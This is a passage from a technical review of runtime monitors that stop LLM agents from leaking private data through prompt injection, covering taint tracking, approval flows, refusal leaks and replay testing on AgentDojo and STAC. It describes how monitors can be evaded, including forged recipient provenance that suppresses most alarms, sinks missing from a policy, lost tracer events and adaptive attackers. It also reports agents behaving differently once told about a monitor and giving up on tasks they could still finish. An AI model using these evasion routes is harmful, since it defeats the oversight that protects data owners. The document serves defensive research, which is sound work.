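Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 came from edits to protected system files that the task hadn't asked for, often while installing software, and seven came from requests to undeclared hosts. The team argues that Tether was right to stop these actions. Taint tracking itself caused the other 17 false alarms, which came from reads of Secret or Sensitive files and amount to about 1.1% of the harmless runs.

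A typical cause is a broad file search. If an agent runs "grep -r" from the top of the file system to find a setting, the search program opens every file it can, including password files and private keys, but may print only a single harmless line. Isolate has a list of the thousands of files the program read before printing that line, and has to treat the line as if it could come from any of them. The benchmark policy forbids the model to read anything Secret, so Tether blocks the search. If the search touched only Sensitive files, Tether would allow it, but T would rise and the agent could no longer upload to outside hosts.

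Isolate already ignores the system files that almost every program reads at startup, but it can't ignore a secret file just because the search probably didn't print it. Tether describes this as a fundamental limit of monitoring through system calls.

A call-level monitor has some advantage here because it receives the search's output. If each line begins with the file's name, as it usually does, the monitor could label the result by the files named. This would be much more precise, but only for a known command in a known format.

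The policy author can also prevent the problem by hiding files. Lamprou and colleagues' tool can hide chosen paths from a command. They used it to hide the system's list of user accounts from code that ran automatically before each commit, and the commits still worked. If an agent never needs the private keys on a machine, hiding them prevents a broad search from leaking them or raising a false alarm over them. Files the agent sometimes needs can't be hidden this way, so for those it is better to tell the agent to search only the project folder.

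### The cost of tracing

Tether traces commands with strace, a standard Linux tool that runs outside the kernel. A traced program has to wait at each system call while strace records it, and programs often make thousands of calls. The Tether paper reports that strace slowed the experiments but gives no figure.

*Diagnosing applications' I/O behavior through system call observability* (2023) reports how much tracing slowed a demanding workload, a benchmark of the RocksDB database. With strace, the benchmark took 1.71 times as long as without tracing, which added 2 hours and 42 minutes. With Sysdig, a tracer based on eBPF, it took 1.04 times as long. With DIO, the paper's own eBPF tracer, which records more detail than Sysdig, it took 1.37 times as long. Most agent commands use the disk far less than a database benchmark does, so strace would usually slow them less.

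The sandbox also slows commands down. In tests by Lamprou and colleagues, commands took between 1.0 and 8.3 times as long in try as when run directly. The largest slowdowns were for very short commands, where setting up the sandbox took longer than the work itself. A command that created no files took about 165 milliseconds in total, so an agent that ran 200 of them would spend about 33 seconds. That is probably acceptable when the model needs several seconds to choose each command. Tether's overhead is likely to be higher because Isolate records reads and writes, which try normally skips to save time.

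An eBPF tracer would be faster, and the Tether team designed Isolate so that it can switch to one. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) measured the overhead of different eBPF hooks. Tracing increased CPU time by anywhere from under 1% to 13%, depending on the hook and the workload, with the highest overhead for file operations. LSM hooks had the lowest overhead when the tracer also had to determine whether the kernel had allowed the operation. A taint monitor needs this information because a file that a program tried and failed to open shouldn't taint anything.

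A fast tracer is of little use if it loses events. Houssel and colleagues also tested five tools that record which processes affected which files. The four that built a graph of these relations lost 90% to 100% of the events in most workloads. The fifth, eAudit, wrote a plain stream of events instead and lost none. Its overhead was 5.9% on the network workload and 12% on the file workload.

One lost event can let a leak past a taint monitor, because a copy that the tracer didn't record keeps its public label. With strace, the program waits at each call, which should prevent lost events. ActPlane avoids them by updating its labels inside the kernel as each operation happens. If Tether switches to a tracer that sends events through a buffer, it should deny the command if the buffer fills.

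### Choosing between the two levels

Each method lacks information that the other has. A call to an email tool names the recipient and contains the text, so a call-level monitor can compare the recipient with the list of permitted readers. At the effect level, the same call may appear only as an encrypted connection to the company's mail provider, whether the message goes to a colleague or a journalist.

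GitHub poses the same difficulty. Isolate can trace an upload to the files behind it, but outside the benchmarks' emulated services it doesn't yet decrypt HTTPS, the encrypted protocol that nearly all web requests use. It can therefore identify the host but not the repository. A rule that allows uploads to GitHub would not distinguish the company's private repository from a new public one, which was the distinction that mattered for the leaked screenshots. The team says a proxy that decrypts the traffic could solve this.

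For shell commands, however, judging the effects works better, because a command's text may not reveal what a script will do. The tool-call systems that Zheng and colleagues tested caught almost none of the violations hidden this way.

When the model retypes something from its conversation, judging a command by its effects is neither better nor worse than judging the call. In that case, Tether's context taint works much like a session-wide label, with the same strengths and false alarms. Tether and a call-level monitor differ in which reads they can record. Tether may miss a document that reached the conversation through a remote tool, and a call-level monitor may miss a confidential file that a script opened before printing a summary.

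A company whose agents use both typed tools and a shell should therefore run both monitors with a shared taint state. Suppose an agent runs a script that prints part of a confidential inventory, then calls an email tool. Only the effect-level monitor records that the script read confidential data, and only the call-level monitor can identify the email's recipient. If the two keep separate states, both may allow the email. If the read raises a shared context taint, the call-level monitor can deny it. This arrangement is inferred from how the two kinds of monitor work, and neither Tether nor ActPlane has been tested with it.

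The table assumes that the effect-level monitor runs on the agent's own machine. An asterisk marks an entry inferred from the published designs rather than stated or tested in the papers.

| Action | Call-level monitoring | Effect-level monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Typed email call | Can check the recipient, the text and the session's label | Can check the mail server's address but usually not the recipient* |
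| Script that opens a connection | May have only the script's name | Can check the files the script has read and the host it contacts |
| Copied file | Can follow copies made with typed tools, but may miss copies made inside a shell command | Can pass the label through any number of copies that it traces |
| Text retyped from context | Can block it with a session-wide label, along with harmless messages | Can block it with a context taint, but only if it recorded the original read* |
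| Tool on a remote server | Can check the arguments and label the result, but not what the server does with the data* | Can check the connection to the server, but not what happens there* |

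## Responding when the rule fires

When the agent tries to comment on the public issue after reading contoso/core, the automaton only reports a violation. The policy must also tell the monitor what to do next. There are six main choices:

| Response | In the GitHub case | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | The comment goes out, and the monitor records it | Nothing, though someone may delete the comment sooner | The leak happens |
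| Stop the run | The session ends before the comment | This leak and any further attempt | All unfinished work |
| Refuse the call | The model gets an error message | This leak, but the agent may try a sink that nobody listed | The comment, even if it was harmless |
| Ask the user | The comment waits for a decision | The leak, if the user reads the request | Time and attention |
| Redact the data | The model writes the comment without access to the private text | A leak of the hidden text | Any task that needs the text |
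| Remove the sink | The comment tool disappears when the agent reads contoso/core | Every later use of that tool | Harmless comments for the rest of the run |

The right response depends largely on whether anyone can undo the action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) has the policy author decide in advance which actions the system can reverse, and requires explicit authorisation for those it can't. Logging is too weak a response to a public comment, because deleting the comment doesn't help once somebody has read or copied it. Logging is more reasonable for a file written to a private folder.

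### From halting a run to editing it

Schneider's automata can only stop the run, whereas Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's edit automata can also suppress or insert actions. An edit automaton takes the actions the agent attempts as input and outputs the actions that take effect.

Suppose the agent reads the issue, reads contoso/core, posts the comment and then runs the tests in contoso/core:

| Monitor | What takes effect |
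|---|---|
| None | Read issue, read contoso/core, post comment, run tests |
| Halts the run | Read issue, read contoso/core |
| Suppresses the comment | Read issue, read contoso/core, run tests |
| Suppresses the comment and inserts a note | Read issue, read contoso/core, leave a private note for the maintainers, run tests |

The inserted note has to be private, because a fixed public reply, such as "a maintainer will look at this", would break Rule A and show outsiders that the monitor had intervened.

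Halting is enough to enforce Rule A, so editing only saves the rest of the agent's work. Editing also makes it possible to enforce some rules that halting can't. "Every release must get an approval sooner or later" is not a safety property, but an edit automaton can enforce it by holding the comment back until the approval arrives, so that either both take effect or neither does. A monitor that asks the user for approval works in the same way. It can hold a comment for an hour because the agent can usually carry on before the comment is posted, but it can't hold back a file read for long, since the model needs the contents to choose its next call.

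### Asking only when safety is uncertain

If a monitor asks about every call, users may start approving without reading, as Claude Desktop users do when they choose "Always Allow". Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, describe a system that asks only when it cannot establish from the labels that a call is safe. It works in four steps:

1. A screener picks out the parts of the conversation that matter for the agent's next step.
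2. RTBAS combines the labels of those parts.
3. It hides every part whose label is more restrictive than the combined label.
4. The model proposes a call based on what remains. If the policy allows the call at the combined label, RTBAS runs it. Otherwise, it asks the user.

Suppose the agent has read contoso/core and is about to post a comment thanking someone for reporting a bug. If the screener judges the private code irrelevant, RTBAS hides it, and the agent can post the comment under Rule A without asking the user. If the comment needs to describe the private code, the code stays visible and the user has to decide whether to allow the comment. A mistake by the screener can spoil the comment or cause a needless question, but it can't leak text that the model didn't receive.

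Zhong and colleagues tried two screeners, a second language model and a small neural network. The neural network uses attention scores, which estimate how strongly each part of the input influenced the output.

On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. Without attacks, task completion fell by 10% with the language-model screener and 7.4% with the attention screener. It fell most on the Slack tasks, to 22% and 33%, because many of them involve reading an untrusted website and acting on it. The test had no user to answer questions, so RTBAS refused every call it would have asked about. Task completion would have been higher with a user who approved the legitimate calls.

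A second test is closer to accidental leaks. Zhong and colleagues wrote 37 cases about shopping, payments and flight booking, in which the conversation could already contain details such as a card number. The counts below come from their reported rates. (The paper's written definitions of its two error rates are swapped, so the column headings follow its discussion of the results.)

| Method | Unnecessary questions (of 37 cases) | Necessary questions not asked (of 37 cases) |
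|---|---|---|
| Ask about every call | 11 | 0 |
| Hide all private data and never ask | 0 | 19 |
| RTBAS, language-model screener | 3 | 4 |
| RTBAS, attention screener | 6 | 4 |

RTBAS is designed so that failing to ask the user for confirmation can disrupt the task but does not leak the secret. For example, if it hides the card number when it should have asked, the booking fails.

RTBAS asks fewer unnecessary questions, but 37 hand-written cases can't show how often it would interrupt real work. Zhong and colleagues also assume that fewer questions lead to more careful answers, but they didn't test this on people. That assumption matters because the remaining questions include those caused by an attack, and a user who approves the GitHub comment out of habit releases the data as if there were no monitor.

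The question should therefore tell the user which private data is about to leave. Someone may be happy to give an airline a card number but not a social security number. With the language-model screener, RTBAS identified exactly the right categories of data for about 70% of tool calls, so many questions would still list too much or too little. On the banking tasks, the screening also increased the average run time from 4.4 to 9.7 seconds and roughly doubled the cost.

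Approvals can also fail because the rule covers too few actions. Tallam points out that a rule requiring approval for one named action misses other actions with the same effect. If only the comment tool needs approval, an agent could put the private text in the title of a new public issue. The rule should require approval for publishing through any tool.

### Who may release the data

Approving a release declassifies the data, so the approver needs the authority to release it. The person running the agent may not have that authority. In the email example, asking Alex makes sense only if Alex is allowed to decide when Marco gets Priya's sales figures. Otherwise, the question should go to Priya or whoever else controls the figures. Tallam's architecture has an "escalate" response for this, which suspends the agent until someone with more authority answers.

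The model must not be able to clear its own taint, because its context can contain an injected instruction claiming that the data is already approved for release. The memo in Dong and colleagues' experiment similarly claimed that the protected fields were required. Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, therefore argues that declassification must happen outside the model's control, and suggests tying each permission to a specific value or transformation.

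These requirements suggest the following procedure:

1. The monitor stores the proposed call, with its exact text and recipient.
2. It finds someone who may release all the private data that the call could contain.
3. It shows that person the text, the recipient and the sources, without any explanation from the agent, because an injected instruction could have shaped it.
4. If the person approves, the monitor sends the stored call itself, so the model has no chance to change it.
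5. The monitor records the approval and leaves the session tainted.

Some tools declassify data by accident. Zhong and colleagues give the example of one tool that is allowed to send private messages and another that returns sent messages as public data. An agent could send a private message to its own user and read it back as public data. To prevent this, the monitor has to label sent messages the way it labels files and saved notes.

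### Removing the sink in advance

A monitor can act when the agent reads data, before it tries to send anything. In Tallam's architecture, a separation rule forbids an agent from combining abilities that are dangerous together, even if it may use each one alone. The standard example is the combination that Rule A forbids. One way to enforce the rule is the "narrow" response, which lets the agent continue with fewer abilities.

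Suppose the GitHub agent may read private repositories, comment privately and comment publicly. When it reads contoso/core, the monitor removes the third ability. Each agent's authority is the intersection of the abilities held along its chain of delegation:

K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

Here K₀ is what the user may do, and each later K is what the next agent in the chain received. If the narrowed agent starts a helper, the helper can't comment publicly either. But an agent that was already running keeps its abilities, so the monitor still has to label any messages the narrowed agent sends to that agent.

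The removal must last as long as the private text stays in the conversation. In Tallam's example, narrowing applies to a single tool call, which is too short for taint. The architecture can also roll an agent back to an earlier state and restore its earlier abilities. This is safe only if the conversation and any files also return to their state before the read.

Removing the tool early blocks the same sends as refusing the comment later, and it keeps the agent from making plans that rely on a tool it can't use. The monitor could also warn the agent before the read so that the agent can post any harmless comments first. But early removal also prevents the agent from proposing a comment that a user might have approved. A tool that only submits drafts for approval would solve this.

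There is little evidence yet on how well this works in practice. In Tallam's tests, a reference implementation of the policy engine took less than ten microseconds per decision and restricted authority correctly in every trial. Tallam has not tested the full architecture on a live agent benchmark.

### Steering the model to a permitted call

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, check each call while the model is still generating it. Their system, Agent-C, has a rule language with a "Seq" condition, which is true if one call comes before another. Rule A for a single private repository might look like this (an illustration):

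```
not Seq(
  read_file(repo = r),     r == "contoso/core",
  post_comment(repo = s),  state(is_public(s)) == true
)
```

The "state" function looks up the current visibility of the repository that would receive the comment. When the model produces the call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, to check whether the extended trace can still satisfy the rule. A comment on a public repository after the private read would break the rule, so Agent-C rejects the call before it runs.

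Agent-C's response to a rejected call depends on whether it has access to the probabilities of the model's next tokens. If it does, it deletes the call and lets the model generate another from that point. Commercial providers don't expose all of these probabilities, so with their models Agent-C has to repeat the whole prompt. If it runs out of attempts, it adds an error message to the conversation.

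Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Typical rules require the agent to identify a customer before opening an order, or to send a refund to the original payment method. The table gives percentages of tasks without an adversarial user:

| Model | Tasks | Followed the rules, alone | Followed the rules, with Agent-C | Completed within the rules, alone | Completed within the rules, with Agent-C |
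|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Retail | 37.7 | 100 | 25.5 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | Airline | 35.3 | 100 | 17.3 | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 93.0 | 100 | 76.5 | 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0 | 100 | 42.0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 91.9 | 100 | 71.0 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3 | 100 | 38.0 | 42.8 |

The evaluation of Agent-C also used 17 adversarial tasks for each setting, in which the user tries to get something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29.4% of the retail tasks on its own and in none of them with Agent-C.

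Agent-C can't let through a call that breaks the encoded rules, so its perfect scores mainly show that the encoding and the software worked. The completion rates are more informative, since a monitor that blocked everything would score zero. But a task counts as complete only if the agent also followed the rules, so some of the gain may come from tasks that the unrestricted agent finished by breaking the rules. With Qwen3-32B, tasks took 44% longer on average with the monitor than without one.

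None of these tasks tests exfiltration through prompt injection, where the results could differ. A customer-service agent that can't open an order usually has an obvious permitted alternative, such as asking for the customer's email address. An agent following an injected instruction may look for another way to send the data, and Agent-C would allow any sink that the rules had missed.

### When a refusal gives something away

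When Agent-C deletes a rejected call, the model gets no sign of the rejection. An ordinary refusal stays in the conversation, and Chinaei argues that it can leak information. Suppose an injected instruction tells the agent to open a file about a merger with a named company. "File not found" suggests that there is no such merger, while "access denied" suggests that there may be one. The agent has read nothing private, so Rule A still lets it post this information. By trying many file names, an attacker could work out what a company is protecting.

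Chinaei calls this causality laundering and built a monitor, the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), to stop it. ARM keeps a graph of calls and the data they return, and adds refused calls to the graph. It links each refusal to the next call, which the refusal may have influenced, and blocks that call.

Chinaei compared ARM with a simple baseline in three hand-built scenarios:

- **A refusal.** The agent tries to read /etc/shadow, the Linux password file, and ARM refuses. The agent then tries to email someone that the file exists.
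- **A chain of tools.** The agent reads an untrusted email about a wire transfer, passes it through a formatting tool and tries to send the result to the finance department.
- **A mixed record.** The agent looks up a contact whose name is trusted but whose email address is not, and tries to write to that address.

ARM blocked the final email in all three scenarios, and the baseline blocked none. Only the first scenario involves a refusal. Ordinary taint tracking could handle the other two. Chinaei says the baseline was deliberately minimal and not a version of a full system such as FIDES.

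Even the first scenario is a weak example of the leak. ARM refuses the read because the path matches a protected pattern, before anything checks the disk. It would refuse in the same way if the file didn't exist, so the attacker can't reliably learn from the email whether it does.

Three successes out of three are very weak evidence. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the result would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 29% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). A monitor that blocked every call would also have succeeded in all three. Chinaei acknowledges that the scenarios don't measure false alarms or coverage, and that the evaluation didn't include a benchmark in which current models choose the calls.

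False alarms could be a serious problem. If ARM followed the published algorithm literally, one refusal would block every later call, because ARM would treat each blocked call as a new refusal. But Chinaei expects ARM to miss leaks in which the agent waits several steps before sending, which suggests the prototype doesn't behave quite this way.

The leak is plausible, and Rule A needs only a small change to cover it. When a read is refused in a clean session, the agent can still publish what it learns from the refusal. A refused public comment doesn't create this problem, because the session is already tainted and the agent can't publish what it learns. The automaton can close the gap by moving to the tainted state when the agent *tries* to read something private, whether or not the read succeeds. One mistaken attempt would then stop the agent from posting public comments, so a company may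 prefer to return the same error for protected and missing files.

In the ActPlane tests, agents corrected far more violations when refusals included an explanation, but a detailed explanation also reveals more to an injected agent about what the company protects. A message such as "This session can no longer post publicly" gives a well-meaning agent enough information to change its plan without identifying the file or kind of data that caused the refusal.

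## Testing the policy and counting false alarms

A policy author can test a rule on recorded runs before relying on it to control a live agent. The monitor processes each recording event by event, as it would during a run, and the author compares its verdicts with what the agent actually did. Researchers call this replay. It has six steps:

1. Collect recordings of attacks and of harmless work. Some of the harmless runs should read private data and later send something to the public, because Rule A can't raise a false alarm on any other kind.
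2. Convert each recording into events, using the same classification of sources and sinks as the live monitor.
3. Replay the events through the monitor.
4. Count the successful attacks on which the rule fires (detections) and the harmless runs on which it fires (false alarms).
5. Note whether each alarm came before the harmful call, at that call or after it.
6. Read the missed attacks and the false alarms one by one, correct the rule or the classification, and test the new version on runs that nobody used for the corrections.

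Kekatos and colleagues followed most of these steps with published recordings from two benchmarks, AgentDojo and STAC, without running an agent themselves.

### AgentDojo and STAC as test data

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Each task is paired with every goal in the same suite (office work, Slack, travel or banking), which gives 629 test cases. After each run, a short program checks the simulated accounts and mailboxes to see whether the attacker succeeded. The label therefore describes what happened in that run, whereas TaintBench labels each scenario by what is supposed to happen.

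Many of the goals don't involve private data. One banking goal, for example, is to send the attacker as much money as possible. Debenedetti and colleagues also found that attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing an authentication code, so probably relatively few of the successful attacks stole secrets. Tests of an exfiltration rule should therefore count those thefts separately. The US AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a modified version of the benchmark, adds goals that involve stealing data in bulk from the office suite.

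The *STAC* benchmark (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) contains 483 chains of two to six tool calls, written by language models, in which only the last call is harmful. In one chain, the agent compresses a patent application, deletes the original because a compressed copy exists, and then deletes all compressed files to free up space. The attacker is the user, or someone using the user's account, and can't plant text in tool results. Rule B could therefore miss a STAC chain that steals private data, but Rule A would still apply. STAC has no harmless runs, so it can't be used to measure how often a rule fires by mistake.

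### Five generic rules

Kekatos and colleagues wrote five rules, each requiring approval before one type of action: deleting something, switching off a protection, paying money, sending data out, or changing a setting or device. A program assigned tools to these types by searching the tools' names for words such as "delete" and "transfer". Only the rule on sending data concerns the usual sinks for exfiltration, and none of the five is a taint rule.

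In the AgentDojo recordings of GPT-4o, 1,931 of 6,680 attacks succeeded, and the rules fired on 1,354 of those (70.1%). They also fired on 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%, 95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%). On STAC, they flagged the harmful last call in 347 of 483 chains (71.8%). Three other monitoring programs flagged the same number, so a bug in the team's own monitor probably doesn't explain the STAC result. But all of them received the same events, so their agreement doesn't show that the tools were classified correctly.

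The AgentDojo results varied widely by suite. (The counts for Slack and travel follow from the published percentages.)

| Suite | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 19 of 24 (79.2%) |
| Slack | 63.9% | 4 of 26 (15.4%) |
| Travel | 16.5% | 3 of 27 (11.1%) |
| Office | 62.9% | 10 of 46 (21.7%) |

Kekatos and colleagues attribute the high rates in banking to payments and similar actions, which are common in both the attacks and the ordinary tasks. The rules missed most of the attacks in travel, where tasks involve few payments or outgoing messages. One travel goal is to reserve the most expensive hotel in Paris. The payment keywords included "book" and "buy" but not "reserve", which may explain some of the misses.

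Kekatos and colleagues conclude that rules with this many false alarms could select runs for human review but shouldn't block calls. The pattern was similar in the recordings of 22 models, where detection rates ranged from 48.4% to 91.7% and false-positive rates from 16.7% to 34.8%. On R-Judge, a third collection, the rules flagged 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones. Most of R-Judge's unsafe records involve harmful text, such as dangerous advice, which a rule about types of action can't detect.

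Some of the "harmless" AgentDojo runs may not have been harmless. The number of these runs in each suite equals its user tasks plus its attacker goals: 16 + 9 in banking (minus one run that made no tool calls), 21 + 5 in Slack, 20 + 7 in travel and 40 + 6 in office work. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo also runs each attacker goal alone, as if the user had asked for it, to check that the agent can carry it out.

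If Kekatos and colleagues counted those runs as harmless because they contained no injection, more than a fifth of their harmless runs asked the agent to do what an attacker wanted. An alarm on such a run is not really a false alarm. The false-positive rate on ordinary tasks could then be from about 15% to 34%, depending on which runs caused the 36 alarms. This is an inference from the counts, and neither team reports it.

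The 6,680 attack runs also repeat the same 27 goals with different user tasks and wordings of the injection. A rule that recognises one common goal can therefore detect hundreds of runs.

### How early the alarms came

In 1,012 of the 1,354 detected AgentDojo attacks (75%), a rule fired before the final harmful call, with a median lead of one call. In the other 342, the first rule fired at the harmful call. A monitor that checks each call before it runs can still stop the call in time, but one that only reads logs cannot. Rule A always fires at the send, so it gives no earlier warning.

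On STAC, the first alarm came at the last call in 297 chains and earlier in only 57. This is expected, because Li and colleagues designed every call before the last to be harmless.

An early alarm may have been triggered by the user's own task rather than the attack. The five rules also fired on 938 of the 4,749 AgentDojo attacks that failed (20%), and many of those alarms may have had the same cause. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and an injected instruction later makes it email a password to a stranger. An alarm on the payment would count as an early detection of the theft. To avoid this, the tester should record which event triggered each alarm and count a detection only if that event was part of the attack.

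### Why the rules reduced to types of action

The AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, so the rules fired on the type of action alone. Kekatos and colleagues attribute the imprecision to the recordings, not to temporal logic, and acknowledge that a list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts.

Better record-keeping would not have solved this. Each AgentDojo run has only one user message, which sets the task at the start, so the user never has a chance to approve anything. STAC's simulated users speak more than once, but they give permission before the harmful step in only 3 of the 483 chains.

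The recordings from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, are very different because its policy tells the agent to ask before changing anything. In 1,039 of 1,980 runs (52.5%), the user gave permission before the agent made a change. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it can't measure detection. Kekatos and colleagues most want a benchmark that combines τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attacks.

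AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge also lack timestamps, so a tester can't use them to check a rule such as "no release more than ten minutes after the approval". Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs to test such rules, and MonPoly, the monitor they used, handled the time limits correctly. Their test shows that the language can express these rules, but it doesn't measure how often agents break them.

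A taint rule is easier to test on AgentDojo's recordings because it depends on reads and sends, which the recordings include. But they have no confidentiality labels, so the tester has to decide which mailboxes, files and accounts count as private.

### Rules about the recipient

Kekatos and colleagues did better with rules that use information the recordings do contain. They describe two banking runs with the same three calls, which read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In the harmless run, the payee is a supplier whose account number appears in the past transactions, while in the attack the payee's number appears only in an email. A rule about unknown payees therefore fires only on the attack, whereas a rule about payments in general can't distinguish the two runs.

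The team compared this rule, and the similar one for email recipients, with the generic rules they refine:

| Suite | Rule fires on | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Any payment | 79.2% | 11 of 25 (44.0%) |
| Banking | Payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 6 of 25 (24.0%) |
| Office | Any sending or sharing | 42.5% | 7 of 46 (15.2%) |
| Office | Email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 5 of 46 (10.9%) |

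These are small samples, but the recordings of other models confirm the improvement. The new rules removed 75 false alarms across 700 harmless banking runs and 37 across 1,376 harmless office runs. They couldn't add any, because they fire only where the generic rules do. They also lost some detections, though the loss was modest here. If nine of the 25 banking runs counted as harmless actually pursued attacker goals, all six remaining alarms could be correct.

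Replacing two rules reduced false alarms much less for the full policy than for those rules alone, because harmless runs often triggered one of the other rules. With both new rules, the share of harmless runs flagged across all suites and models fell only from 29.0% to 24.2%, while detection stayed almost the same (69.9% before, 69.4% after). A tester should therefore report the false alarm rate for the full policy as well as for each rule.

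An attacker can forge the evidence that a recipient is known. When the rules accepted provenance copied from untrusted text, forged details suppressed the alarms for 94% of 403 flagged banking attacks and 99% of 203 flagged office attacks. A stricter version accepts only recipients returned by the agent's own lookups. None of the forgeries that Kekatos and colleagues tried worked against it, and it caused no extra false alarms or missed attacks. It would still fail if an attacker controlled the lookup tool.

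The weak and strong versions gave identical results on the original recordings and differed only on the forgeries, so the test set should include attempts to deceive the monitor as well as the agent.

### Reading the errors

The team's first list of keywords had two faults. The keyword "ack" matched "Slack" in 595 calls, each of which stopped the rules from firing for the rest of the run. The list also misclassified some tools that only retrieve information, such as counting a search for recent transactions as a payment. Correcting both faults raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the false-positive rate from 31.7% to 29.3%.

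One of the STAC chains suggests that a similar problem remains. The agent searches a database, reads from it, calls a tool named `confirm_for_deletion` and then deletes something. The monitor raised no alarm on this attack because it treated the third call as an approval, but the tool's name doesn't show whether any person confirmed the deletion.

A more accurate classification of tools can also increase false alarms. Kekatos and colleagues labelled 54 tools by hand, and the keyword-based labels matched theirs on 47. Using the hand labels raised detection to 79.9% and the false-positive rate to 43.9%. The hand labels identified more risky actions, and the generic rules fired on them in both attacks and ordinary work. A tester who finds this pattern should change the rules, because further work on the classification won't make them more selective.

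### What each event should record

Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every event in future benchmarks. The table uses their field names, with illustrative values for the GitHub agent's public comment.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| timestamp | 6 October, 14:03:22 |
| actor | The coding agent |
| tool | The GitHub server's comment tool |
| action | Post a comment |
| object | The public issue |
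| recipient | Anyone who can open the issue |
| source | The content of contoso/core |
| approval_id | None |
| session_id | Session 18 |
| state_before | The issue has no comments |
| state_after | The issue has one comment |
| trust_domain | Public repository |

Current benchmarks record the tool and the action, and sometimes the object and the recipient. None of the three collections has a real timestamp, an approval identifier, a session identifier, the two states or the trust domain. The software that runs the agent has all this information when it makes a call, so recording it would take little work. The approval field would be empty in a benchmark like AgentDojo, where the user has no chance to approve anything.

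Rule A needs one more field on every event that brings in data, either a confidentiality label or a list of permitted readers. A trust domain can show that the issue came from a stranger, but none of the twelve fields records that contoso/core is confidential.

### How many alarms would be real

A false-positive rate means little without an estimate of how common attacks are. If p is the share of runs that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then:

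share of alarms that are real = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

The table applies the formula to 100,000 runs, assuming 1 in 1,000 is an attack. It uses the rates for the five generic rules and the rates *Tether* reports for the runs it could trace.

| | Five generic rules | Tether |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 70.1% | 100% |
| False-positive rate | 29.3% | 4.7% |
| Attacks flagged (of 100) | 70 | 100 |
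| Harmless runs flagged (of 99,900) | About 29,200 | About 4,650 |
| Real alarms | About 1 in 418 | About 1 in 47 |

The two sets of rates come from different recordings, and the 1 in 1,000 figure is an assumption, so the table only illustrates the arithmetic and doesn't rank the systems. Nearly all of the difference comes from the false-positive rate. Even if the generic rules had caught every attack with the same false-positive rate, about 1 alarm in 293 would have been real.

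Even a detector that catches every attack would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1% for half its alarms to be real. To be 95% confident that a policy's rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 harmless runs with no false alarms, and the runs would have to resemble the agent's real work. The 123 harmless runs from GPT-4o are far too few to establish this.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes a hypothetical small computer network that writes a million log records a day, 20 of which belong to intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, two thirds of its alarms would be real only if it wrongly flagged no more than about 1 record in 100,000. Axelsson believed, but didn't test, that staff who received mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore every alarm.

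Axelsson's rate is per log record, so testers can't compare it directly with a rate per run. If a rule wrongly fired on 0.1% of calls, independently of the other calls, about 5% of 50-call runs would have at least one false alarm. Testers should therefore give the unit with every rate.

### What happens after a block

Replay can show where a rule first fires, but not what the agent would do after being blocked. In a recording of the GitHub attack, the comment went through, and any later events followed from that. A live monitor would block the comment, and the model would receive an error message that isn't in the recording. It might give up, ask the user, rewrite the comment or put the private text in a new issue. Replay may overstate the protection if the agent finds a sink that the policy doesn't list. It may also give a wrong estimate of how much a false alarm disrupts the task, because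 the agent might recover at once or abandon the task.

This matters less if the monitor ends the run at the first alarm. *SafeMCP* (2026) argues that replay matches live behaviour for such monitors, since stopping the run only cuts the recording short. This holds only if the agent doesn't change its behaviour because it knows about the monitor. In the *agent-risk* (2026) experiments, announcing a checkpoint in the prompt raised the abort rate above what replay had predicted, while results for an unannounced checkpoint were compatible with the prediction.

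Live tests show that an agent can react badly to a block. For *AgentGuard* (2026), three reviewers examined 300 runs of a coding agent with learned guardrails. The guardrails reduced the agent's useful work in 55 of the runs, and the main remaining problem was that the agent gave up on tasks it could still have completed safely.

The wording of a refusal also affects how many tasks an agent completes. Replay can't measure this effect because it would produce the same alarms whatever the wording. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested five Qwen models on simulated customer-service tasks. The models completed 72.7% of tasks without a monitor, 68.9% when a refusal said only that the call had not run, and 70.9% when it also named the broken rule and gave a hint. The more detailed refusal helped four of the five models, but the largest completed fewer tasks with it (71.2%, compared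 with 75.9%).

Attackers adapt as well. Li and colleagues tried to protect GPT-4.1 with a prompt that told it to weigh harms against benefits before each call. After the attacker's first request for the harmful step, 58.6% of attacks had succeeded. After two more requests, which the attacker adjusted to the agent's replies, 86.7% had succeeded. A recording that stopped after the first request would have made the defence look much stronger than it was.

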